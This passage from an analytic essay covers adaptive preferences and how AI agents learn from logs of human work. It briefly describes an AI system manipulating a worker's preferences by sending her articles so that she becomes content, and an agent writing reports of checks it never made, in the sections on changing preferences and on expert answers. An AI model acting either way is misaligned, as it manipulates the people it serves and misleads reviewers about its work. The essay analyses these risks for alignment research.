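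New options can also change what people believe about the old ones. In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura discuss, somebody accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine, because the offer reveals something about the host. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by distinguishing what people choose from what they expect to follow. Tea at a house presumably free of cocaine is a different outcome from tea at a house where people take it. Lifting the bar could instead make old options more attractive. If the worker had avoided every promotion because she expected the company to treat women badly, she might now apply for posts that had always been open to her, so her old choices among the permitted posts would be a poor guide too.

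In 2021, Thoma defended the view of preferences as choices by including a person's beliefs in the description of their options. Beck gives two rules for these descriptions. They must match what the person believes about the options and their consequences, and they must include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the choice. On this account, Sam chose a spoonful of what looked like avocado cream. Someone who usually drinks coffee but has tea before an important meeting is also consistent, because their options are different on meeting days. Economists can then describe the pattern without a theory of how the mind works. Thoma considers this an advantage because one economic theory can cover people who decide in very different ways.

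Beck objects that the second rule reintroduces motives, since the features that would change a person's choice are the ones that the person's preferences respond to. The objection isn't decisive, because an observer could discover that meetings matter by watching on enough mornings, as long as some had meetings and some didn't. Beck imagines watching the coffee drinker only on days without a meeting. The record fits the rule "always coffee", which fails on the next day with a meeting. A log made entirely under one constraint has the same gap. Under Thoma's rules, we would mention the bar if it affected the worker's choices, but nobody ever saw her choose without it, so the log can't show whether it did. Adopting Hausman's view doesn't let the analyst learn this from the log either, though it does give the analyst a reason to ask her what she thought was possible.

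### Preferences that adapt

The third premise fails if the constraint changed what people wanted. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, starts from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. He argues that the fox's opinion can hardly justify keeping the grapes out of reach, since the fox thinks they are sour only because it can't reach them. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would conclude that the fox loses nothing, because it doesn't want the grapes. A company would be making the same argument if it defended its bar on women by pointing out that none had applied in twenty years.

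Elster calls such a preference an adaptive preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that he means an unconscious process that spares people the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. Learning that something is less good than it looked is a different process. Other writers use the term more widely, for resignation after a lifetime of habit. Experiments support the general tendency, and Kay, Jiminez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, link it to a motive to bring preferences into line with expectations. If expectations are enough, a worker could lose interest in a post because she thought her chances were poor, even if no rule excluded her.

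The fox changed its belief about the grapes, but it could instead have kept believing they were sweet and stopped caring for sweet things. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* separates models in which only a person's information changes from models that also allow changes in prior beliefs or basic desires. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) argues for distinguishing the states that people lump together as adaptive preferences, because they call for different responses. A worker who has persuaded herself that supervising is all paperwork may change her mind after a week of doing it, but one who has lost the wish to be in charge probably won't.

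### When to defer to an adapted preference

Even when a preference has adapted, an analyst is often right to treat it as the one that counts. For example, nobody thinks we should try to restore a child's lost wish to fly like a bird. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) repeats Martha Nussbaum's example of a child who gives up this wish and so avoids a lifetime of frustration.

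Nussbaum contrasts the child with women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or buses and saw nothing wrong with this, since they had known nothing else. Both had adapted to a limit, but Nussbaum distinguishes them using a list of central capabilities, the things that everyone should be able to do or be. Nothing like flying is on the list. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum admits that the list contains items that many women have not wanted for themselves, and limits the paternalism by making the goal capability (having the option) rather than functioning (using it). On this view, the company should open the supervisor's post to women even if none has ever asked for it, and doesn't need to know which of the three histories is true. The system that suggests vacancies still has to decide whether to mention the post to her.

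Terlazzo accepts that this approach leaves people free to live by their own convictions, but thinks it lacks a second kind of respect. When a state officially declares that certain things are part of any fully human life, it tells citizens who disagree after careful thought that they are wrong about their own good. Terlazzo thinks an acceptable account must also treat people as authorities on how their lives should go.

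Serene Khader tries to keep that authority while still allowing intervention. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed under conditions that did not favour flourishing, and that we believe the person might change after examining it and experiencing better conditions. In her view, outsiders who suspect such a preference should work out with the people concerned what flourishing would mean for them and how to bring it about.

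A worker who stopped wanting to be supervisor probably has no adaptive preference by this definition, because a person can flourish on a boiler crew. She does have one by Elster's definition if the bar caused her to stop wanting the job. The disagreement matters for anyone who plans to correct a log for adaptive preferences, since they would correct different entries depending on which definition they used.

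Khader also describes three ways in which outsiders misread choices:

- They take someone who is making the best of a bad situation to be content with it. They could wrongly decide that the worker had stopped wanting the post when she was only barred from it.
- They overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because refusing her husband could cost her both her income and her physical safety. Her choice is no sign that she is indifferent to the infection.
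- They mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. A worker who never wanted authority could look to an ambitious manager like a victim of the bar.

The reviewer finds these distinctions useful but asks why Khader calls some preferences adaptive while allowing that they are perfectly rational. If the choice was sensible and only the conditions were bad, it seems clearer to call it a choice made under bad conditions. The reviewer's wording is better for reading a log, because it leads readers to consider the missing options before they judge the person.

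### From preferring to valuing

Even if the first three premises hold and the analyst has found out what someone really preferred, philosophers can disagree about whether that preference is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Thomas Hill's example of a wife who defers to her husband in everything. She moves to another city for his career, treats her own friendships as insignificant by comparison, and seems entirely content. Her choices are consistent and nobody forces them. On some accounts, her preferences are autonomous because she identifies with them completely. Many feminist philosophers disagree because, they argue, a habit of servility has left her with few interests of her own.

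Less extreme cases are common. The worker may have ranked staying on the crew above promotion because her husband would have resented her higher pay. In Hausman's sense she preferred to stay, since she took everything into account, but saying that she valued the lower wage would be misleading.

The best reply is that somebody has to judge what a person values, and other people may do it worse than the person herself. Terlazzo's second kind of respect supports this reply. So does the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's argument that even a woman who stays with an abusive husband may do so autonomously, if she has thought critically about it and rejected the alternatives. These arguments favour deferring to what people conclude after reflection, but a personnel file that records only that someone stayed in her job doesn't show whether she reflected. The reply therefore supports asking people about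 their values more than it supports inferring them from the log.

### After the bar is lifted

New behaviour can help to distinguish the worker's three possible histories.

| History | At the first vacancies | After some years with women in the post |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the post and was barred | She applies | She has already applied |
| She stopped wanting it | She does not apply | She may apply if the wish returns |
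| She never wanted it | She does not apply | She still does not apply |

Suppose the analyst starts by considering the three equally likely. Allowing for chance and circumstances, the analyst expects her to apply in the first year with probability 0.6 if she was barred, 0.1 if she stopped wanting the post and 0.05 if she never wanted it. If she applies, the probability that she had wanted it all along rises from a third to

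$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.1 + 0.05} = 0.80$$

If she doesn't apply, the probability of the first history falls to $0.4/(0.4 + 0.9 + 0.95) \approx 0.18$, and the probabilities of the second and third are 0.40 and 0.42. A year without an application is therefore fairly good evidence against the first history, but it barely helps distinguish the second from the third.

Waiting longer may not tell them apart either. If the lost wish never comes back, the second worker behaves like the third for the rest of her career. An application after five years could come from an old wish that has returned, a new one that she formed by watching other women do the job, or only a need for money. Even a worker with the first history may not apply, because she may doubt that the company means it, expect trouble from the crew, or be two years from retirement.

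*Three analyses of sour grapes* treats how decisions made in different situations relate to each other as a central difficulty in modelling adaptive preferences. To use a later choice as evidence about an earlier wish, we have to assume that something stayed the same between them, and whether anything did is part of what we want to know.

Evidence from before she could have adapted would be more useful. She may have asked about the post in her first month, or applied for a similar one at a company without a bar. If women who joined after the change apply much more often than the older women did once the bar was gone, the bar probably caused some of the older women's lack of interest, though the two generations may differ in other ways. Asking her directly could also help, but if she has stopped wanting the post, she may have forgotten how much she once wanted it.

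The company can act sensibly without settling the matter. Suggesting a vacancy to somebody who doesn't want it takes only a minute of her time, whereas running a boiler at an untried load risks an accident. Even an 18% chance that she has wanted the post for twenty years is ample reason to mention it.

### Changing preferences in AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act according to what people want or value, and much of the work treats preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues argue against this. They object that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it, and that some values may resist comparison on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

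For the personnel system, the relevant role might be a fair careers adviser, who would tell every qualified person about a vacancy regardless of what they had applied for before. This has the advantage of avoiding the doubtful inference from the worker's record. But it doesn't remove adaptation, because the people who negotiate the standard bring preferences formed under the old rules. If the whole crew had come to see supervising as men's work, they might agree on a standard that suited that view.

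*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) drops the third premise. Most models of AI decisions use one fixed reward function. The paper's dynamic-reward Markov decision process uses a family of them, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where $\theta$ describes what the person currently wants. The same event can be good under one $\theta$ and bad under another, and the system's actions can change $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment techniques may then reward a system for questionable influence over what people want.

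Suppose, for example, that the worker now values the supervisor's post at 10 and her present job at 2. If the system suggests the vacancy, she has a 30% chance of getting the post. The system could instead send her a stream of articles about how miserable management is, and she would then value her present job at 6.

| How the outcome is scored | Suggest the vacancy | Send the articles |
|---|---|---|
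| By what she wants now | $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 2 = 4.4$ | 2 |
| By what she wants afterwards | 4.4 | 6 |

A system that maximises her later satisfaction will send the articles, deliberately creating an adaptive preference. Scoring the system by her present wishes prevents this. But if twenty years under the restriction have already made her content, that rule gives the system no reason to suggest a trial week that might change her mind. A rule against any influence on her wishes would exclude both the articles and the trial week. Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of alignment and found that each could either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

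*ProgressGym* (2024) addresses changes in values across whole societies. It describes the risk that AI systems trained on today's values will reinforce them and lock in moral mistakes that people have not yet noticed. It provides nine centuries of text and 18 language models trained on historical text, and sets three tasks: follow values as they change, predict how they will change next, and manage the feedback between people's values and an AI system's. Methods that assume fixed values can't attempt these tasks, so it also provides two kinds of baseline methods: lifelong algorithms, which keep updating as values change, and extrapolative algorithms, which try to project the change forward.

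The same doubt applies to old texts as to the worker's file. Suppose the share of writers who approve of women as supervisors rises from 10% to 30% to 50% over three successive decades. A straight-line projection gives 70% for the next decade. If the share rose because people reconsidered what women are owed, it may well keep rising. If most of the rise followed the repeal of a law that had kept women out of such posts, many writers may have approved all along but said so only once the question became practical. The rise could then stop once all of them had said so. The projection also can't show whether the change was moral progress, because judging that requires a standard that the texts do not supply.

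## Training AI agents on records of human work

Most expert logs are by-products of other work, but AI companies now also record people's work to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software. A company making its own recordings could include the constraints people worked under, but in the main public example, Meta recorded mostly clicks, keystrokes and screens.

### What Meta and OpenAI collected

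In April 2026 Meta told its American employees about tracking software for their work computers, part of a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the software would capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of work apps and websites. RTÉ reports that the list includes hundreds of websites, among them Google, GitHub and Slack.

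Meta's stated purpose was to teach agents to use a computer. A Meta spokesperson told Roytburg that the company's models "need real examples of how people actually use them". According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), the internal announcement described the models as good at research and coding but weak at basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a broader, longer-term aim, a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. Employees couldn't opt out on a work laptop, but Meta did not use the software in Europe, where privacy law and worker protections prevented it.

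*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that by early June, Meta had responded to staff objections by letting them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. On 22 June the company suspended the programme because anyone at Meta could read the sensitive data it had collected, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). The programme was still suspended in mid-September, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed. Business Standard adds that Meta has not explained whether it trained any model on the recordings. There is therefore no public evidence of what an agent would learn from them.

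Lapsed constraints matter little if the goal is only to teach an agent to use menus, because the agent can see where a menu has moved. But the same recordings also show which option the employee chose, and that choice may depend on a constraint. In the earlier example, staff entered a cost of five dollars for free goods because their purchasing software refused an order for zero. A keystroke log would show a 5 followed by an accepted order. A new employee might try zero first, and the recording would then include the refusal. More experienced employees type 5 straight away, so their recordings show less of the constraint.

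The right to pause would also leave gaps in the recordings. Employees had worried about the software capturing passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, so pausing was a reasonable protection. But an agent trained on the remaining recordings would have few examples of how people handle confidential papers.

OpenAI has collected finished work instead. Roytburg reports that OpenAI asked contractors, through a company called Handshake AI, to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs after removing confidential material. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* adds that contractors also supply the original request. The request is useful because it describes part of the situation the expert was responding to, but removing confidential material can hide other parts. If a consultant recommended the cheaper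 supplier because the client was short of cash, the consultant would have to delete the information about the client's finances that explains the recommendation.

### Recovering auditors' rules from their clicks

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller project, recorded two auditors at a large Chinese delivery company. The auditors decide appeals about liability for damaged parcels, approving or rejecting each one and assigning it to a category. The software recorded window changes, typed text, browser events and every click, with a small screenshot of the area around each click. This produced 555 recordings of individual cases.

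A model that can read images then turned 476 of the recordings into structured records of the systems the auditor consulted and the auditor's observations, reasoning and decisions. The recordings did not capture the auditors' thoughts, so the model largely reconstructed the reasoning. A language model used these records to write a first set of rules in plain text.

The first rules did not help. On 111 test cases, five language models made the same decision as the auditors 69.2% of the time on average with the rules and 70.3% without them. When shown five worked examples instead of the rules, they matched the auditors 73.3% of the time.

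Zha and colleagues then refined the rules over eight rounds. In each round, a model applied the rules to between 10 and 20 cases. The researchers grouped its errors by cause (a missing rule, a wrong rule, or two rules in conflict) and fixed each cause with a targeted change. Three of the causes were conventions that no document described:

- The audit software displays a parcel's current liability code, which a reviewer may have changed during the review. A rule from the third round treated the code for shared liability as a reason to reject, and in the fifth round accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. The corrected rule relies on the words reviewers use for their actions.
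- When a reviewer's comment starts with "C:", the reviewer is reassigning liability, which amounts to approving the appeal.
- Headquarters sometimes acts on an appeal without granting what the appellant asked for, so action alone does not mean approval.

The refined rules raised the models' average to 78.9% on the 111 cases. The models also chose the right category in 55.0% of cases, up from 39.4%. But the researchers had used the same cases to find the errors, so these figures are weak evidence of how the models would perform on new cases.

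For daily use, the company has the rules written as 1,193 lines of ordinary code that doesn't call a language model. A person extended this code over 22 days. The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched the reviewers' for this code, for Anthropic's language model Opus 4.6, and for approving every appeal.

| Test cases | Approve everything | Opus, no rules | Opus, refined rules | Program |
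|---|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used to develop the program | 74.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 | 79.6 |
| 1,462 set aside before the 22 days | 76.6 | – | – | 77.3 |
| 894 from a recent week | 74.6 | – | – | 76.8 |
| 139 left out of the rule refinement | 77.0 | 82.7 | 77.2 | 74.1 |

The program's best result, 79.6%, comes from cases its developers knew. On the 1,462 cases they had set aside, it did only 0.7 points better than approving every appeal, well within the margin of error. In that set, it identified 29% of the appeals that reviewers had rejected, and 53% of its rejections were correct. That is about 99 correct rejections and 88 wrong ones, a net gain of 11 cases.

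On the last set, Opus did better without any rules. Zha and colleagues suggest that a strong model follows written rules even when its own judgement is better. This was less of a problem for weaker models, whose own judgement was worse. Kimi K2.5, for example, rose from 50.4% to 73.2% with the first-draft rules. The overall score doesn't show one benefit of the refined rules. Opus found 90% of the rejected appeals with them and 56% without them, although it also wrongly rejected more appeals.

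### What agreement with reviewers measures

All these scores measure agreement with the company's current reviewers, so a rule can raise them by capturing either good judgement or a workaround. The "C:" prefix could be a workaround that reviewers adopted because the software has no field for reassigning liability. If the company added that field, reviewers could stop using the prefix, and a program that looked for it would miss their approvals.

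The prefix may also be useless for deciding new appeals. If it comes from the same review the program is supposed to predict, it is a consequence of the decision, like the dashboard light that comes on after the driver brakes. A program that has to decide before anyone has commented would have no prefix.

The program's default rule, which decides most cases, is to approve the appeal if the record shows intact packaging and phone calls provide no reliable evidence. This rule could reflect a limit on the evidence auditors can get. Zha and colleagues would like to add photographs of the damage, and once a photograph can settle a case, approving it for lack of evidence no longer makes sense. Reviewers who looked at the photographs would disagree with the default, but the old cases would still support it.

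At least one comment in the code does give a reason for preferring to reject too many appeals rather than too few. A person can reconsider a rejection, but an approval is irreversible. If the company ever made approvals reversible, an engineer could use this comment to find which choices to revisit. Any decision log should store reasons like this one.

Agreement is also an unreliable measure because the reviewers saw the system's advice before they decided. Suppose they would agree with it on 70% of appeals if they worked alone. If seeing the advice changes their minds in one out of five disagreements, measured agreement rises to

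$$70\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 76\%$$

without any improvement in the advice. Zha and colleagues call this their most important methodological caveat for anyone who evaluates a system this way. They propose a test in which reviewers decide without seeing the advice.

The advice's influence on reviewers also affects how well the system keeps up with change. The company collects cases where reviewers overrule the advice, and about five errors with the same cause start a new round of refinement. This is an advantage over training once on an old log, because if a policy changes and reviewers follow the new one, their disagreements will show up within days. An automated version of the refinement costs $5 to $10 a cycle, compared with about 70 hours of expert time. But the method depends on reviewers who notice the change and aren't swayed by advice based on the old policy.

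Zha and colleagues also expect that cases where the program rates its confidence as high could eventually skip human review. On the 139 cases, the program gave a high confidence rating to 70% of its correct decisions and 64% of its wrong ones. Skipping review of high-confidence cases would let through nearly two-thirds of the errors and remove the disagreements the system learns from.

### Keeping the circumstances with the action

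A correction is more informative than a click because it explains what should have happened. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, built a memory for agents that stores each correction along with who made it, when they made it, and the condition under which it applies. A language model turns the corrections into short instructions, and the system supplies each one just before the step where the agent needs it. For example, a security analyst who wants the agent to check access policies before network settings has to tell it only once.

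Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested the approach on 71 scenarios in financial analysis and customer support. In each scenario, the agent received corrections to its work on one company and then a task about another. The agent averaged 95% for following the corrections, compared with 55% for a system that retrieved passages from old sessions. The researchers wrote the corrections themselves and used simulated tools with fixed outputs, so results with real users could be lower.

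The test measures whether the agent obeys corrections, and obeying them is only as good as the corrections themselves. In the system, a person's later correction replaces their earlier one. When people disagree, the agent follows the person making the request if they have expressed a view. Otherwise it follows the majority of corrections, or gets no instruction if there is no majority. Suppose three boiler operators told an agent to keep the load at 60 while a valve was cracked, and a fourth has told it to go to 100 since the repair. When a new colleague asks for a setting, the agent follows the majority and says 60, even though those three corrections were made before the repair.

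The system also learns from failed tool calls. If a tool rejects a request and then accepts it in a different form, the agent can store an instruction to use the second form from the start. With this workaround, the agent stops trying the first form, so it has no way to discover if somebody later fixes the tool.

Systems that learn from screen recordings can handle some changes better. *UI-Mate* (2026), by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team, describes an agent that turns a recording into a series of subtasks. Each subtask has a goal, a test for completion, and a description of the recorded actions in words instead of screen coordinates. The agent checks the live screen before each action and relies on the screen when it conflicts with the recording. The developers trained the agent on cases where the recording matched the screen, differed from it, or was irrelevant.

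On 33 long office tasks, giving an agent a recording raised its rate of complete success from 17.2% to 35.4%. The recordings showed a stronger agent completing the same tasks, so this result isn't evidence that an agent can adapt a person's old routine to new conditions. A second set of 45 tasks tests this more closely, using human recordings of related but different work.

An agent that gives the screen precedence over the logs can handle changes that are visible there, such as a button that has moved or a warning that no longer appears. It would probably still enter a cost of five dollars for free goods, because a cost field that now accepts zero looks the same as one that rejects it.

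The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes software that keeps a more complete record. For every step, it stores what the agent observed, what it did and how the application responded. It also keeps the finished files and an assessment of the result. An engineer could use such a record to check what was on the screen when the agent acted, which the old hospital tables often don't show. However, these records cover AI agents rather than people. A person at the same screen might act on something a colleague had told them, and the software would not record that either.

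### Answers from people who know more than the model

Recorded work can also teach a language model to make things up. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, made this argument in 2023, drawing on a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI. Developers often train models on good answers written by people. Suppose an engineer is asked what pressure a certain valve can bear and writes "16 bar". The example teaches a model to state what it knows if it already learned this fact in earlier training, but otherwise teaches it to answer such questions with a precise figure whether or not it knows one.

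The writer can't avoid this by being careful, because the answer is true and the writer has good grounds for it, but the model lacks those grounds. In the terms used for expert logs, the writer's knowledge is hidden context. The effect also depends on the model being trained, so the same set of answers could be harmless for a large model but train a smaller one to guess. Conversely, a writer who honestly answers "I don't know" can train a model to give that answer to questions it could have answered correctly.

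Gekhman and colleagues tested part of this in 2024. They sorted factual questions by how reliably a language model could already answer them, then trained copies of the model on data with different shares of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. After learning them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could answer before. Stopping the training early prevented many of these errors. The experiment supports the argument but doesn't fully confirm it, because it used short factual questions and the extra errors could partly reflect lost knowledge instead of a new habit of guessing.

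In another 2024 experiment, which examined the mechanism more directly, Kang and colleagues found that when a model is asked a question outside its knowledge, its answer tends to resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those answers were confident, the model guesses confidently, and if they expressed uncertainty, it does too. Developers can therefore reduce confident guessing by changing the training answers to questions the model can't answer, but they first have to identify those questions.

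Work records contain many statements based on checks the writer made outside the record. For example, an auditor may write "packaging intact" after phoning a parcel's recipient, and a boiler operator may write "no vibration" after listening at the valve. An agent trained on such records can learn to write the same words in its reports, even if it has no telephone or microphone with which to make the checks. Its report would look exactly like a careful expert's, so a reviewer who checks only the form would approve it.

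Letting the model answer and then scoring the answer avoids this problem, as Schulman argued, because the score depends on what the model itself knows. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3. A model that is right with probability $q$ gains by answering only if

$$q - 3(1 - q) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \quad q > 0.75$$

A model trained on these scores should learn to answer when it is more than 75% sure. Without the penalty, guessing would always score at least as well as admitting ignorance, so training would reward the guessing it was meant to reduce.

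### A model's own output as evidence

The other fault arises because a language model produces its actions as text, which then becomes part of the input from which it predicts the next step. Ortega and colleagues showed in 2021 that a model trained to continue expert records will treat its own actions as evidence about facts that only the expert knew. They called the resulting errors auto-suggestive delusions.

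Suppose a model learns from the shift logs of many boilers, half with sound valves and half with cracked ones, and the logs don't say which is which. When demand is high, operators with a sound valve choose a load of 100 on 90% of days. Those with a cracked valve do so on 1% of days, by mistake. The model now takes over a boiler whose valve it knows nothing about. It picks a load by imitating the logs, and happens to write "100". If an operator had written this, it would be excellent evidence of a sound valve. Since the model wrote it without any knowledge of the valve, it is no evidence at all:

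$$p(\text{sound} \mid 100) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.99, \qquad p(\text{sound} \mid do(100)) = 0.5$$

A model that predicts the log perfectly will use the first figure. It will continue the log as an operator with a sound valve would, keeping the load at 100 and perhaps adding that the valve is in good order. Each such sentence makes another like it more likely. The clone that kept pulling its first lever made the same mistake, but a language model can also write down the false conclusion, and a person may believe it.

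The two faults can reinforce each other. A model that has learned to write "no vibration" without listening for any will then treat those words as a report from somebody who listened, and raise the load.

More human logs would not help, because the first figure is correct for entries written by people. Ortega and colleagues showed that ordinary supervised training can teach the right treatment if the training signal covers the model's own actions. An expert, or a program that knows the answer, has to indicate the best next step after the model has acted. Reading the instruments also helps. In this example, checking the valve's inspection record before setting the load would show the agent whether the valve is sound. If the only evidence is a noisy sensor, a model that is already 99% sure the valve is sound may attribute a warning to sensor error.

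### Whether training on outcomes solves the problem

Reinforcement learning on outcomes addresses both faults because the model acts on its own knowledge and learns from the results of its own actions. The NorthCUA team first trains its agent on successful runs, then uses reinforcement learning as the agent attempts tasks in desktop and web software, since an agent working on its own can reach situations that never occurred in the demonstrations. A program written in advance checks the result of each attempt, for example whether an exported invoice file highlights the overdue invoices. Training compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average.

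How much this helps with a lapsed constraint depends on where the check comes from. Suppose the purchasing software now accepts a cost of zero, but an engineer wrote the check from old orders and requires a cost of at least five dollars. Out of eight attempts, six enter 5 and pass, and two enter 0 and fail. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.75, so the attempts score

$$1 - 0.75 = +0.25 \;\text{ for entering 5}, \qquad 0 - 0.75 = -0.75 \;\text{ for entering 0}$$

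Training would make the correct entry rarer. If the check instead tested whether the supplier received a correct order, the signs would reverse and the agent would unlearn the workaround. Reviewers' past decisions are a poor source of checks for the same reason. An agent rewarded for matching the parcel auditors would learn their conventions, including obsolete ones, more thoroughly than a clone would.

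The practice environment matters as much as the check. An agent that practises on a copy of the old purchasing software will correctly find that zero fails there. If a simulated boiler has a cracked valve and penalises anything above 60, an agent would learn to stay at 60, and it could not discover through more practice that the plant has since replaced the valve.

Even with a current environment and a good check, the agent has to try the action that the old constraint ruled out. Agents usually start from imitation, which makes such actions rare. If the imitator chooses a load of 100 once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes it is

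$$1 - 0.999^8 \approx 0.8\%$$

Over 10,000 groups, this gives about 80 chances to learn. That may be enough in a simulator, but learning at this rate is far too slow on a real boiler. If the imitator never takes an action, there are no chances to learn from it. Developers can make these chances more frequent by telling the agent to explore higher loads, but they would do so only if they already suspected that the limit no longer applied.

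A capable model can learn some of what the log lacks from recent text. For example, it could learn that American clinicians no longer need a waiver to prescribe buprenorphine, or that tweets can exceed 140 characters, and give less weight to old records. It can't learn local facts from general text, such as that one plant replaced a valve in March or that "C:" means approval at one delivery company.

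The evidence from the parcel appeals is mixed. Opus did best without rules on the 139 cases, which suggests that general ability can matter more than rules recovered from experts. But without rules it matched only 43.8% of decisions on the 993 production cases. When Zha and colleagues let Opus decide cases that the program would have approved by default, agreement fell by 1.0 to 4.3 points on all three production sets, mainly because Opus rejected appeals that the reviewers had approved. Some of those rejections may have been better decisions than the reviewers', but a score based on agreement counts them all as errors.

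Telling the model what has changed takes less work than training it further. Given the old log and a note that the new valve is safe up to 120, a capable model could probably work out that a load of 100 is now acceptable. It might still follow the log, since Opus did worse on the 139 appeals when it had written rules to defer to. Engineers can test this before relying on the note by giving the agent the same logged cases with and without it. With the note, the load should rise on days when demand was above 60 and stay the same on other days. If the load never rises above 60, the agent is still following the old limit.
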